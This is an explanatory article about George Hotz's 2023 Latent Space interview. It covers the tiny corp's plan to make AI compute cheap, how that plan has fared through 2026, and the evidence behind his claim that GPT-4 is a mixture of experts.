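# George Hotz on the Latent Space podcast, June 2023: cheap AI compute, the GPT-4 rumour and the case for open AI

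## What was the episode, and who was speaking?

*Commoditizing the Petaflop*, released on 20 June 2023, is a Latent Space podcast interview with the American programmer George Hotz, known online as geohot. Hotz had recently announced a company, the tiny corp, which aims to make the computing power behind artificial intelligence cheap and widely owned, and most of the conversation is about how to do that. He also said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was a mixture of eight models, and argued that the danger from AI lies in the companies and governments that control it.

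Latent Space is a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, the people who build products with AI models. Its hosts are Shawn Wang, who goes by swyx and edits the newsletter, and Alessio Fanelli, at the time a partner at the investment firm Decibel. The interview was episode 18. The hosts billed it on its web page, *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, as "the world's first interview with George Hotz on the tiny corp", and the podcast's general description lists it among the show's exclusives.

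They recorded it in a San Francisco studio about a week before release. Late in the conversation, Fanelli says that "today" is the sixth anniversary of "Attention Is All You Need", the Google paper that introduced the transformer, which is the network design behind GPT-4 and nearly every other language model. The paper appeared on 12 June 2017, so the recording dates from about 12 June 2023.

The title comes from the company's slogan. Hotz wrote "We will commoditize the petaflop" in *the tiny corp*, an undated slide deck. A commodity is a good, such as copper or wheat, that buyers can get from any seller and choose mainly on price. Hotz complained that computing power did not work like that. The same amount of it was worth less to an AI developer on an AMD chip than on an Nvidia chip, because developers had written their software for Nvidia.

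### Hotz before the tiny corp

Hotz became famous at 17, just before he left New Jersey for college, for unlocking the iPhone. Apple's first iPhone went on sale in June 2007 and worked only on AT&T's network. That summer Hotz spent 500 hours with a soldering iron and got one running on T-Mobile, according to the Associated Press' *Hacker picks iPhone’s lock* (2007). A group of online collaborators helped him. He was due to start that week at the Rochester Institute of Technology, which presented him as the first person to break the phone's tie to AT&T. Fanelli, introducing him sixteen years later, says that Hotz traded the first unlocked iPhone for a Nissan 350Z and three new iPhones. According to ABC News' *iPhone Unlocker Swaps Phone for 'Sweet' Car*, he did make that trade, but with the second phone he unlocked.

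Hotz next targeted Sony's PlayStation 3. In January 2010 he announced that he had gained access to the console's memory and its hypervisor, the software layer that controls what the machine can run. That December a hacking group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had made a mistake in the digital signatures the console uses to recognise approved programs. Days later Hotz posted the console's private key on his website, which let people sign their own programs so that the console would accept them. Sony sued him on 11 January 2011, alleging copyright infringement and computer fraud, among other things. Hotz recorded a rap song about the case, and in April he settled, agreeing never to hack a Sony product again. Fanelli calls him "one of the first people" to break into the console, which seems about right given fail0verflow's work.

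In *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), divides his working life into hacking, from 2007 to 2014, and AI since then. On the podcast he says he came to AI through the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a body of Wikipedia text into the smallest possible file. A program that compresses text well has to predict what comes next, as a language model does. Hotz was trying statistical methods, with little success, around the time the researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small neural network that wrote imitation Shakespeare. Hotz concluded that neural networks were compressors and were the right approach.

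In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), Hotz recalls that at 15 he found a web page about the singularity, the idea that machines will one day far surpass human intelligence. The page was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the view that such machines would probably kill everyone. Hotz writes that it depressed him to learn that machines would be better than him at everything, and that he started cutting school. So he had known the AI safety movement's ideas for most of his life when he disagreed with them in 2023.

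In 2015 he founded comma.ai, which makes a device that helps to drive an ordinary car. His dealings with regulators there bear on his later plans for computing power. Reuters (2016) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles sent him a cease-and-desist letter in January 2016. Hotz replied that the state's rules did not cover his product, since a human driver had to watch it constantly. In October, just before the $999 Comma One was to go on sale, the federal road-safety regulator sent him a letter threatening daily fines. Fortune (2017) reported that Hotz scrapped the product and gave the technology away in November. Because the code was then public, regulators could no longer withdraw it by writing to one company.

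Fanelli treats the two letters as one and says that comma.ai then became a "research only project". Hotz objects that the company's device is "a consumer product" with a one-year warranty. The company calls it a "dev kit", a term for hardware meant for developers, but he says the label is there to put off customers who would have a problem with it and has nothing to do with the government.

By late 2022 Hotz had had enough of running Comma AI. Tesla North's *Comma AI’s George Hotz ‘Taking Time Away’ from the Self-Driving Company* (2022) quotes the letter in which he stepped back. He planned the Tiny Corporation, which would have under 1,000 lines of code and fewer than three people. He called it "a hobby" and wrote that it would "still not change the course of history." He also took a twelve-week internship at Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought, and quit in under five weeks.

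Half a year later the hobby was a company with investors, and Fanelli opens by asking what happened in between. Hotz answers, "Seeing Sam Altman go in front of Congress." Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified to the US Senate in May 2023 and asked for regulation of AI. Hotz concluded that the government might nationalise Nvidia or restrict who could get AI hardware, and he wanted to make that impossible "structurally". His more practical reason was that he was buying chips from Nvidia and Qualcomm and found both companies hard to work with.

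OpenAI had released GPT-4 three months earlier and kept its size and design secret, so a specific number from a well-known engineer was bound to spread.

### Compute, petaflops and weights

*Compute* is the processing power that people use to train or run AI models. It is usually measured in arithmetic operations per second. A *petaflop* (PFLOPS) is a million billion operations per second, or 1,000 teraflops (TFLOPS). AMD's RX 7900 XTX, a graphics card that sold for $999, does 123 TFLOPS, so eight of them provide roughly one petaflop in theory, though real programs never get all of it.

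A card like that is built around a *GPU*, a chip designed for graphics that does many multiplications at once. This also suits neural networks, where most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Most of those multiplications don't depend on one another's results, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units finishes them much faster than a chip with a few complex ones.

The numbers that a model learns are its *parameters*, or weights, and they determine what it does. *Training* means setting them from data, and *inference* means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Hotz pointed out that training a model for longer improves it without making it more expensive to run, whereas a model with ten times the parameters costs about ten times as much to run. He therefore expected startups and individuals to want small models.

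*FP16* is a number format that uses two bytes per number. The largest model in Meta's LLaMA family, released in early 2023, has 65 billion parameters, so it needs 130 gigabytes in FP16. That would just fit on the tinybox, the computer that the tiny corp was planning to sell, which was to have 144 gigabytes of GPU memory. Hobbyists were already shrinking models further by storing each parameter in one byte or even half a byte. Hotz did not trust the half-byte versions. Rounding so coarsely loses information, and he said he had looked for proper tests of how much worse the models became and found none.

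An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone may download and run. Hotz wrote in November 2026 that he was running Kimi K3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, on machines he owns. GPT-4's customers send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back, but they never receive the parameters, so nobody outside the company can simply count them.

### What they talked about

After the question about Altman, the conversation turns almost immediately to tinygrad, the tiny corp's software for building, training and running neural networks. Hotz explains how it combines several arithmetic steps into one to reduce memory access, and admits that it was still about five times slower than PyTorch, the standard software, on Nvidia's chips. He says AMD's driver kept crashing his whole computer until he emailed the company's chief executive, Lisa Su, whose staff sent him a fixed version. Just after the half-hour,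 he discusses the tinybox and the difficulty of fitting six GPUs into a machine that is quiet enough to sit under a desk and runs off one wall socket. GPT-4 comes up at 43 minutes. The later conversation is looser and covers hiring by paying strangers for pieces of code, a two-wheeled robot from comma.ai, Hotz's wish to merge with a machine through an "AI girlfriend", whether AI will kill everybody, Elon Musk, and what was wrong with the second *Avatar* film.

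The parts of the interview that matter most for AI policy are very short. The GPT-4 chapter lasts three minutes, and Hotz describes the model's design in about half of that. His direct answer on whether AI will kill us takes less than a minute. He adds to his view in his opening remarks about Congress and in a few minutes near the end, on how open AI research is and on the politics of speeding it up. He doesn't develop a full argument in any of these parts, and the hosts hardly press him.

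Hotz did not claim equal authority on every subject. He knew tinygrad better than anyone, and he had run driving software in real cars for years. But he said he was not "an expert on like the latest up-to-date" work on language models, and that he knew "some rough numbers" about GPT-4 but less about how OpenAI had trained it. He was "relatively unimpressed" by the chatbots of the day, although he also believed that machines would replace everything in about twenty years.

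Listeners seem to have focused on the GPT-4 rumour. Latent Space's page for the episode links to follow-on discussions on Twitter, Reddit (three) and the programmers' forum Hacker News (two). Right after the links, the hosts ask people not to "obsess too much over the GPT4 discussion as it is mostly rumor". They add that they spent much more time on the hardware and software, on which they call Hotz the foremost authority.

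### Two versions of the recording

The audio runs just under 73 minutes and the YouTube version, Latent Space's *Petaflops to the People*, runs about 83, so their timestamps differ. Hotz gives his GPT-4 numbers at 43:30 in the audio and 49:48 in the video. The question about AI killing us comes about 1 hour 2 minutes into the audio and about 1 hour 11 minutes into the video.

Most of the video's extra ten minutes is pauses and false starts that the audio edit removed, but it also cut a few substantive passages. In these, Hotz says that tinygrad had grown to 2,800 lines and that TensorFlow, Google's rival to PyTorch, "actually collapsed" under its own complexity. The hosts also take longer to guess which chip besides Nvidia's people really use for training (Google's TPU), and one wrongly suggests Apple's Neural Engine. After the goodbyes, a host compares the result with "Friedman", presumably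 the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had interviewed Hotz before.

One cut does change an argument. In both versions, Hotz explains OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 by saying that secretive companies are always hiding something unimpressive. In the video he makes an exception for Apple, but the audio leaves it out. Because Apple is one of the most successful secretive companies in the world, the exception makes his rule much weaker evidence about OpenAI.

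Anyone quoting the interview should check the recording, because both transcripts are machine-generated and garble names. For example, comma.ai becomes "Kama", and NCCL, Nvidia's software for passing data between GPUs, becomes "Nickel". In the video transcript, "cease and desist" becomes "season disease", and GPT-4's "100 person years" of training become "100% years". Some errors are harder to spot because the sentence still makes sense. Hotz imagined a network of tinyboxes that rent out their spare time. A box that sent false results would be banned for life from "the network" in the audio transcript, but from "the internet" in the video transcript.

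The video transcript doesn't name the speakers, and the names in the audio transcript are unreliable wherever people talk quickly. For example, the audio transcript attributes part of Hotz's answer on AI risk to swyx, including the start of Hotz's reading of "The Goddess of Everything Else", a fable by the blogger Scott Alexander.

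## How did Hotz plan to make AI compute cheap, and has it worked?

Hotz planned for the tiny corp to fix the software for AMD's undervalued chips, then sell the chips in a box at a profit. In the slide deck for investors, he compared one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that cost at least $10,450, with ten of AMD's RX 7900 XTX gaming cards, which together cost $9,990. The ten AMD cards had four times the computing power and six times the memory. They also drew almost nine times the electricity, but he reckoned they were still a "3x+ better buy" after three years of power bills. Almost nobody in AI bought them because AMD's software was so bad.

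Hotz planned for his company to write its tinygrad software first, then sell boxes of gaming cards, then make its own circuit boards, then its own chips and perhaps one day its own chip factories. Most AI chip startups had begun with the chip. Hotz thought this was backwards, because a startup that can't write fast software for a mature AMD card won't manage it for its own first chip. On Latent Space he pointed out that Google had written TensorFlow before making its chip, and that it was the only company besides Nvidia whose chips people really used for training.

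Hotz raised $5 million. In the funding announcement, posted as geohot in May 2023, he mocked investors who back chip startups on a 3% chance of success. Later in the post, he told his own investors that he also had a 3% chance of "dethroning NVIDIA".

### Why a small team might manage it

Hotz thought he could catch up with Nvidia because neural networks need less from a chip than ordinary programs do. Ordinary programs constantly branch on values they have just computed. The memory they will need can't be determined in advance, so chip designers devote silicon and power to circuits that predict it. A neural network performs the same reads, writes and arithmetic in the same order every time it runs, and only the numbers change, so software can schedule everything beforehand. In 2023 tinygrad enforced this regularity by letting programmers ask for item 3 of a list but not item *y*, where *y*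 is a number the program computes as it runs. Hotz estimated that 95% of models fit the restriction.

Tinygrad also had a short list of basic operations, with 12 (Hotz says about 25 on the podcast). PyTorch's developers had boasted of cutting theirs from more than 2,000 to 250. To run tinygrad on a new chip, a developer has to write only tinygrad's few operations for it. Matrix multiplication isn't one of them, because tinygrad builds it from multiplication and addition.

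Tinygrad merges steps, which programmers call *fusion*. Hotz's example was A×B+C. Suppose A, B and C are lists of N numbers each. In two separate steps, the GPU first reads A and B and writes their product to memory, which moves 3N numbers. It then reads the product back, reads C and writes the answer, which moves another 3N. In one fused step, the GPU reads A, B and C, keeps each product next to its arithmetic units while it adds C, and writes only the answer, so it moves 4N numbers instead of 6N.

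The saving matters because moving the data takes much longer than the arithmetic. With a billion FP16 numbers in each list, an RX 7900 XTX needs at least 12.5 milliseconds to move the data in two steps and 8.3 milliseconds in one. The arithmetic takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the card's peak rate. Fusion saves more on longer chains. For six lists multiplied together, it cuts the traffic from 15N to 7N.

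To fuse steps, the software has to know what comes next. By default, PyTorch sends A×B to the GPU as soon as it reaches that instruction, before it has got to the "+C". tinygrad records the operation and runs it when the program needs the result. Hotz admitted that PyTorch's compiler could already fuse A×B+C. He said it would fail on longer chains, but also that he wasn't sure what its newest component did. PyTorch 2.0, released that March, could fuse longer chains too, so fusion alone was not going to put tinygrad ahead. His better argument was that tinygrad did it in so little code that a few people could adapt it to a new chip.

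### The 2023 tinybox on paper

The first tinybox was to hold six RX 7900 XTX cards and cost $15,000. Together, six cards provide 738 TFLOPS in FP16 and 144 gigabytes of memory, which they can read at 5.76 terabytes per second.

Bandwidth limits how fast the box can answer one person. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPUs have to read every weight once. The largest LLaMA is 130 gigabytes, so at 5,760 gigabytes a second the box can write at most 5,760 ÷ 130, or about 44, tokens a second, which is several times faster than most people read.

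Power was a tighter limit, because six cards at 350 watts each need 2,100 watts and the single wall socket supplied 1,600 for the whole box. Hotz planned to throttle the cards. He said a GPU at half power still gives 80% of its performance.

Hotz estimates that the human brain runs at 20 PFLOPS, and he calls that amount of computing power a *person of compute*. His funding announcement puts the price at about $1 million to buy or $100 an hour to rent. Matching it would take 27 tinyboxes, which would cost about $407,000, or roughly 60% less than the purchase price in the announcement. By Hotz's own account, though, comma.ai had just built 1.5 persons of compute for about $500,000, or $333,000 per person, so a company that could assemble its own machines was already paying less than the tinybox price.

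His boldest sales claim was a comparison with Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. A machine with eight H100s cost about $400,000. Hotz first said that for the same money he would build a computer "10x better", then settled on "5x faster for the same price" for 90% of what most companies train. Tinyboxes fall short of 5x even on peak figures. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 TFLOPS in FP16 (the doubled figure in its brochures assumes that half the weights are zero), so eight of them do 7.9 PFLOPS. For $400,000 a buyer gets 26.7 tinyboxes, which do 19.7 PFLOPS. That is 2.5 times as much, or about twice as much if throttling slows the tinyboxes by 20%.

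Hotz had a custom machine in mind that would cut spending on everything except the GPUs. But five times the H100 machine's computing power would take about 322 of the AMD cards. The cards alone would cost $322,000 at retail prices and would draw over 110 kilowatts, compared with roughly 10 for the H100 machine.

The tinybox also had slower links between its GPUs, which have to exchange results constantly when they train one model together. Hotz gave a speed of 60 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for linked A100s, and thought a tinybox could train models of up to about 7 billion parameters. This didn't worry him much, because he expected the best chatbots to be small models from teams that had done a thousand training runs. That prediction has held up badly, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

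### The company's record

In 2023, tinygrad ran five times slower than PyTorch on Nvidia's chips, partly because it didn't yet use their special units for multiplying grids of numbers. On Qualcomm's GPUs, it ran comma.ai's driving model twice as fast as Qualcomm's own library, which Hotz guessed had ten engineers working on it. In December 2025, Hotz wrote in *Five years of tinygrad* that it now "outperforms PyTorch on many workloads", though he gave no figures. By then the company had six people and 18,935 lines of code, and was selling about $2 million worth of computers a year.

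The AMD half of the plan nearly failed. The driver trouble continued after AMD's 2023 fix, and in March 2024 the tiny corp paused its AMD box. It soon reversed that decision after finding an obscure AMD debugging tool. According to the hardware news site TechPowerUp, the company then offered a red box with AMD cards for $15,000 or a green one with Nvidia cards for $25,000. "If you like to tinker and feel pain, buy red," it advised. Customers who wanted a machine that simply worked had to pay $10,000 more for Nvidia, the premium Hotz had set out to remove. TechPowerUp reported 583 preorders, so demand wasn't the problem. It also reported a $1 million order for the parts of 100 boxes, or $10,000 a box.

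Hotz's short-term goal in 2023 was to get AMD's chips into MLPerf, a competition in which companies train the same models as fast as they can. He did this in June 2024, when the tiny corp trained an image classifier on its own computers, including the AMD version. AMD itself first entered a year later. It then contracted the tiny corp to enter its MI350X data-centre chip by training Llama 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The entry the company described in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) was for Llama 8B, a fiftieth of the size, on single machines. Still, the company ran the chips with its own driver, which is impressive for such a small team, and said the driver was faster than the standard one.

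Meanwhile, AMD's own software had improved a lot. In the same round, AMD (2026) reported that its MI355X came within 5% of Nvidia's B200 on one language-model test and within 6% on another. Its hardware partners came within 6% of AMD's own results. Chips that perform alike whoever sells them are close to what Hotz meant by a commodity. But these are expensive data-centre chips, and AMD did most of the work itself.

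Hotz's plans have since grown from a computer for the desk to a data centre. In March 2026 he was raising $20 million at a $200 million valuation, according to TBPN Digest's *Recursive self-improvement is the new AGI* (2026). He wanted to buy an $11.5 million building in Oregon with five megawatts of power and fill it with 3,000 of AMD's next gaming cards. The company would run models there and sell their output by the token, which he hoped would bring in $600,000 a month. In the 2023 deck he had been willing to run a cloud only if customers asked for one and he could sell them the box too. Selling tokens may well be the better business, but it does not give anyone an AI they own, which was the point of the funding announcement.

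The company is also taking preorders for the exabox, a $10 million computer in a shipping container. daily.dev's *tiny corp begins accepting pre orders for their 10m exabox* reports a $100,000 deposit and first deliveries in mid-2027. One exabox could supposedly complete a training run of 3×10²⁴ operations in ten weeks at half its peak speed. That implies a peak of about 1,000 PFLOPS, or 50 persons of compute. If the figure is for FP16, each PFLOPS would cost $10,000, half the price in the first tinybox.

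### Has a petaflop become cheap?

The company's recent prices allow a rough check. *Tinybox pairs an older 32-core EPYC processor with DDR4 memory* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported an $11,000 box with four of AMD's RX 9070 XT gaming cards. When critics called it expensive, the company replied, "We strongly encourage others to compete with us." Two weeks later, *You can't currently order a Tinybox with Nvidia GPUs* (Amir, 2026) reported that a six-GPU AMD version had gone up by $3,000. In November the company sold out of a $60,000 box with four refurbished MI300X data-centre chips in three days, and the price then rose by $29,000 (Amir, 2026, *Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM*). The table compares these boxes with the 2023 design and with the tinybox pro, an earlier Nvidia model described in Tom's Hardware's *AI accelerator tinybox pro goes up for preorder for $40,000*. The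 peak speeds for the 2026 boxes come from AMD's specifications.

| Machine | Price | FP16 peak | GPU memory | Price per PFLOPS | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 tinybox, six RX 7900 XTX | $15,000 | 0.74 PFLOPS | 144 GB | $20,300 | $104 |
| tinybox pro, eight RTX 4090 | $40,000 | 1.36 PFLOPS | 192 GB | $29,400 | $208 |
| October 2026, four RX 9070 XT | $11,000 | 0.78 PFLOPS | 64 GB | $14,100 | $172 |
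| November 2026, four MI300X, after the rise | $89,000 | 5.2 PFLOPS | 768 GB | $17,000 | $116 |

So a petaflop in the cheapest box costs about 30% less than in 2023. Used chips have also become cheaper. In October 2026 a seller listed 9,600 used A100s for $60 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. That is $6,250 each, including the machines that house them, so the 64 needed for a person of compute would cost $400,000. In 2023 the same 64 chips cost between $640,000 and $1 million. This is real progress, but far from the 50 rival suppliers "competing to drive the price to zero" that Hotz had hoped for.

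Memory, which is what someone running a model at home needs most, has become more expensive, mainly because of AI data centres. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December 2026. Smaller number formats have made up for the higher price. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 in a format that takes about half a byte per parameter, so Hotz's old worry about hobbyists' crude rounding doesn't apply. At that size, the memory to hold a billion parameters costs roughly $90 in the $11,000 box, compared with about $208 at two bytes per parameter in the 2023 box.

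Even so, Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. The tiny corp's answer is a $30,000 box that keeps most of the model on sixteen solid-state drives and copies weights to the GPUs as they need them. The company claims 40 tokens a second, but nobody outside it had tested that when TechRadar's *Tiny's new AI workstation is anything but* went through the arithmetic in November 2026. Kimi K3 uses 55 gigabytes of its weights for each token, and the drives can deliver 238 gigabytes a second, which is enough for about four tokens. Reaching 40 would require the GPUs' own memory to already hold nearly all the weights each token needs, but it has room for only 8% of the model. Predicting which weights will be needed next might achieve that, as might rounding the weights more coarsely, but the company hasn't published its method.

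The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a person with $30,000 can own a machine that runs a model fairly close to the frontier, though perhaps slowly. Cheaper machines are limited to models further behind. The $11,000 box holds at most about 120 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Kimi K3 has. But small models improve quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a single top gaming card matched the frontier of less than a year earlier.

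Hotz wrote in 2023 that "we risk large entities controlling the majority of the compute in the world", and Epoch AI estimates that a handful of American cloud companies do own most of it. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, has about 946 megawatts for its computers, enough to power some 590,000 tinyboxes at 1,600 watts each. The tiny corp's sales of $2 million a year would amount to at most about 130 boxes at the original price, and at that rate it would need more than 4,000 years to sell 590,000.

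Home machines could only rival such a site by working together, and Hotz doubted that they could train a model that way. He pointed out that a fast internet connection carries 0.125 gigabytes per second, less than 1/400 of what the links inside a tinybox carry. He thought shared inference would work, because little data has to pass between machines. He was too pessimistic about training. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread over three continents. Each site worked alone for 100 steps before sharing a compressed summary of its changes, which cut the traffic about 400-fold, nearly the same factor as the gap Hotz had described. But the sites used data-centre servers with eight H100s each, and the model was small even for 2024.

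## Was Hotz right that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts?

Hotz was probably right that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts and about right that it has nearly 1.8 trillion parameters in total. He was less reliable on the number of experts, and his description of how OpenAI trained them doesn't fit a normal mixture of experts. OpenAI doesn't seem to have ever confirmed the design, so the evidence comes mostly from leaks.

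On Latent Space, swyx suggested that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters. Hotz answered that it was "220 billion in each head, and then it's an eight-way mixture model". (He evidently used "head" to mean one of eight sub-models, though it usually means one part of a transformer's attention mechanism.) He said that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times and had "some little trick", and added, "They actually do 16 inferences". He didn't explain the trick or the 16 inferences, and he didn't name a source.

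Eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion. Rickard, blogging about the interview, gave the answer to the same multiplication as 1.2 trillion.

### How a mixture of experts works

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and these networks hold most of the model's parameters. In a *dense* model such as GPT-3, every token passes through the whole of every feed-forward network. In a *mixture of experts*, most layers have many feed-forward networks, called experts, side by side and a small *router* that chooses among them.

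Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses two for each token. A token arrives as a list of numbers, *x*.

1. The router multiplies *x* by its own weights, which gives a score for each expert.
2. It keeps the two highest scores, say 2.0 for expert 3 and 1.0 for expert 7.
3. It converts them into weights that add up to 1, here 0.73 and 0.27.
4. Only experts 3 and 7 run, and the layer adds 0.73 times the first output to 0.27 times the second.

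The layer's output is y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i* and gᵢ(x) is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router didn't select. The next layer has its own router and experts, so the same token may take a different route there.

Eight complete models running side by side would each read the whole prompt and predict the next token, and a further step would combine their predictions. This would take eight times as much computation as running one model. An expert in a mixture, by contrast, is only a piece of one layer. It can't predict a token by itself, it relies on attention that all the experts share, and developers normally train it together with the router and the other experts.

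Hotz's "same model eight times" blurs this difference, and people who repeated the rumour blurred it further. KDnuggets' *GPT-4* (2023) had "8 Models in One" in its headline. Willison (2023), in *24th August 2023*, wrote that GPT-4 was rumoured to be several 220-billion-parameter models, "maybe 8?", each with its own specialty, though Hotz had said nothing about specialties.

Because only some experts run, a mixture has two sizes. The *total* parameters determine how much memory it needs, and the *active* parameters determine how much work it does for each token. OpenAI published the breakdown for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion parameters in the feed-forward part, 0.96 billion in attention and 1.16 billion in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*,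 each token uses 4 of 128 experts, or about 3.58 billion of the feed-forward parameters. Adding attention and half of the table parameters (OpenAI counts only the output table as active) gives 5.1 billion active parameters out of 116.8 billion.

### Where the evidence came from

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the model "Transformer-style" but gives no further details of its architecture, size, hardware or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". A transformer can be a mixture of experts, so the description is consistent with Hotz's claim but doesn't support it.

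Ten days after GPT-4's release, the news site Semafor reported that the model had 1 trillion parameters. The article, quoted in Thompson's *GPT-4* (2023), drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's history. Its figure is well below Hotz's total, though the sources may have been giving a round number.

Within two days in June, three people said or hinted that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing, hinted at it on the 19th. Bing used GPT-4, so he was the best placed of the three to know, but The Algorithmic Bridge notes that he never confirmed it explicitly. The Hotz interview came out on the 20th. Later that day Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch who worked at Meta, wrote that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around without saying it publicly. He gave the same figures as Hotz, 8 × 220 billion parameters and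 sixteen rounds of inference.

Chintala's post shows that Hotz hadn't made the rumour up, but it is weak confirmation because both men may have heard the same numbers from the same person. Chintala also wrote that the experts had trained on different data, which Hotz hadn't said. The articles that followed add almost nothing, and KDnuggets' account shares whole sentences with The Algorithmic Bridge's.

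The most detailed evidence came on 10 July from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and used only some of them for each token. They cited "many sources" but named none. The paid part of the article soon leaked. According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, used two of them for each token, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The leaked text also gave about 55 billion shared parameters for attention. These figures imply a total of about 1,831 billion parameters (16 × 111 + 55), with about 277 billion (2 × 111 + 55) used for each token.

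SemiAnalysis probably had its own sources rather than simply copying Hotz. In January 2023, two months before GPT-4's release and five months before Hotz spoke, Patel published an article on how GPT-4 would get past the practical size limit for dense models. His later figure for the number of experts also differs from Hotz's.

GPT-4's speed is also evidence, and it depends less on insiders. Patel and Wong point out that GPT-4 generated text at human reading speed on A100 chips. The leaked text describes 128 GPUs in sixteen groups of eight, with each token passing through the groups in turn. For a single user, only eight GPUs are reading weights at any moment, at a combined rate of roughly 16 terabytes a second. A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes up 3.6 terabytes in FP16, so it could generate only about 4 tokens a second. A mixture that reads 277 billion parameters per token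 could generate up to 28. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 is a mixture, because a dense model with 277 billion parameters would be just as fast. But if GPT-4 is anywhere near as big as the leaks say, it almost has to be a mixture.

In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a 1.8-trillion-parameter model called "GPT-MoE". Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) reports that many people took it for GPT-4. Nvidia supplied OpenAI's chips and may well have known GPT-4's size. But SemiAnalysis's figure had been public for eight months, and Nvidia could have used it as a realistic example.

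OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed the claim since. Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman went to trial in 2026 and made many internal documents public. The exhibits listed by The Verge (2026) include a 2015 email exchange about founding OpenAI, but the trial does not appear to have revealed anything about GPT-4's design. In August 2026, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, writing about GPT-6, still called GPT-4's parameter count of 1.8 trillion an estimate.

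### Eight experts or sixteen?

Hotz's figures and SemiAnalysis's may be two versions of the same information. SemiAnalysis described sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters, two of which run for each token, so about 220 billion expert parameters are in use at a time, out of nearly 1.8 trillion. Someone who heard those two totals could easily have concluded that there were eight experts of 220 billion. This is a guess, but it would explain why the totals agree so closely while Hotz has half as many experts.

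It might also explain the "16 inferences", if 16 was really the number of experts. Quotewise has an undated quotation in which Hotz calls GPT-4 a "16 weight mixture-model with 8 sets of weights". "16 weight" is probably a mishearing of "16-way", which would mean he had both numbers and wasn't sure how they were related.

Other people took the number sixteen more literally. Chintala wrote of "16-iter inference", and The Decoder attributed to Hotz the claim that GPT-4 produces sixteen outputs and improves them one after another, though he hadn't said this on the podcast. Sixteen successive passes through 220 billion parameters would require reading 7 terabytes for every token. On the hardware described in the leak, GPT-4 would have generated about two tokens a second, which is slower than most people read.

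SemiAnalysis's count of sixteen experts is better supported, since it comes with a routing rule and parameter counts that add up. Neither count necessarily describes the model customers were using by mid-2023. Chintala thought OpenAI had probably "distilled" GPT-4 by then, which means training a smaller model to imitate it.

### Had OpenAI run out of ideas?

Hotz called mixtures "what you do when you're out of ideas". In his account, OpenAI couldn't make a model bigger than 220 billion parameters and had already got what it could from longer training, so it trained eight models of that size. But 220 billion wasn't a technical limit, since Google had trained PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, in 2022. Patel and Wong thought the real obstacle was the cost of running a large dense model for millions of users, which a mixture reduces.

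Hotz was right that the design wasn't new. The Decoder noted that the idea was about thirty years old and that Google had already used it in its Switch Transformer language model. But developers have since adopted it almost everywhere. SK Telecom explains in its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) that it chose the design using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's quality from its size and training. A mixture gave it more parameters for the same computing budget. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is also a mixture and uses 8 of 512 experts for each token, according to Lockwood's *MAI-1*.

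The table compares the leaked GPT-4 figures with those for open-weight models. Most of the figures come from the developers' own reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and the *Kimi K3* model card on Hugging Face. The DeepSeek R1 figures come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
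|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as leaked | 1.8 trillion | 277 billion | 15% |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| A.X K1 (2026) | 519 billion | 33 billion | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
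| Solar Open 2 (2026) | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

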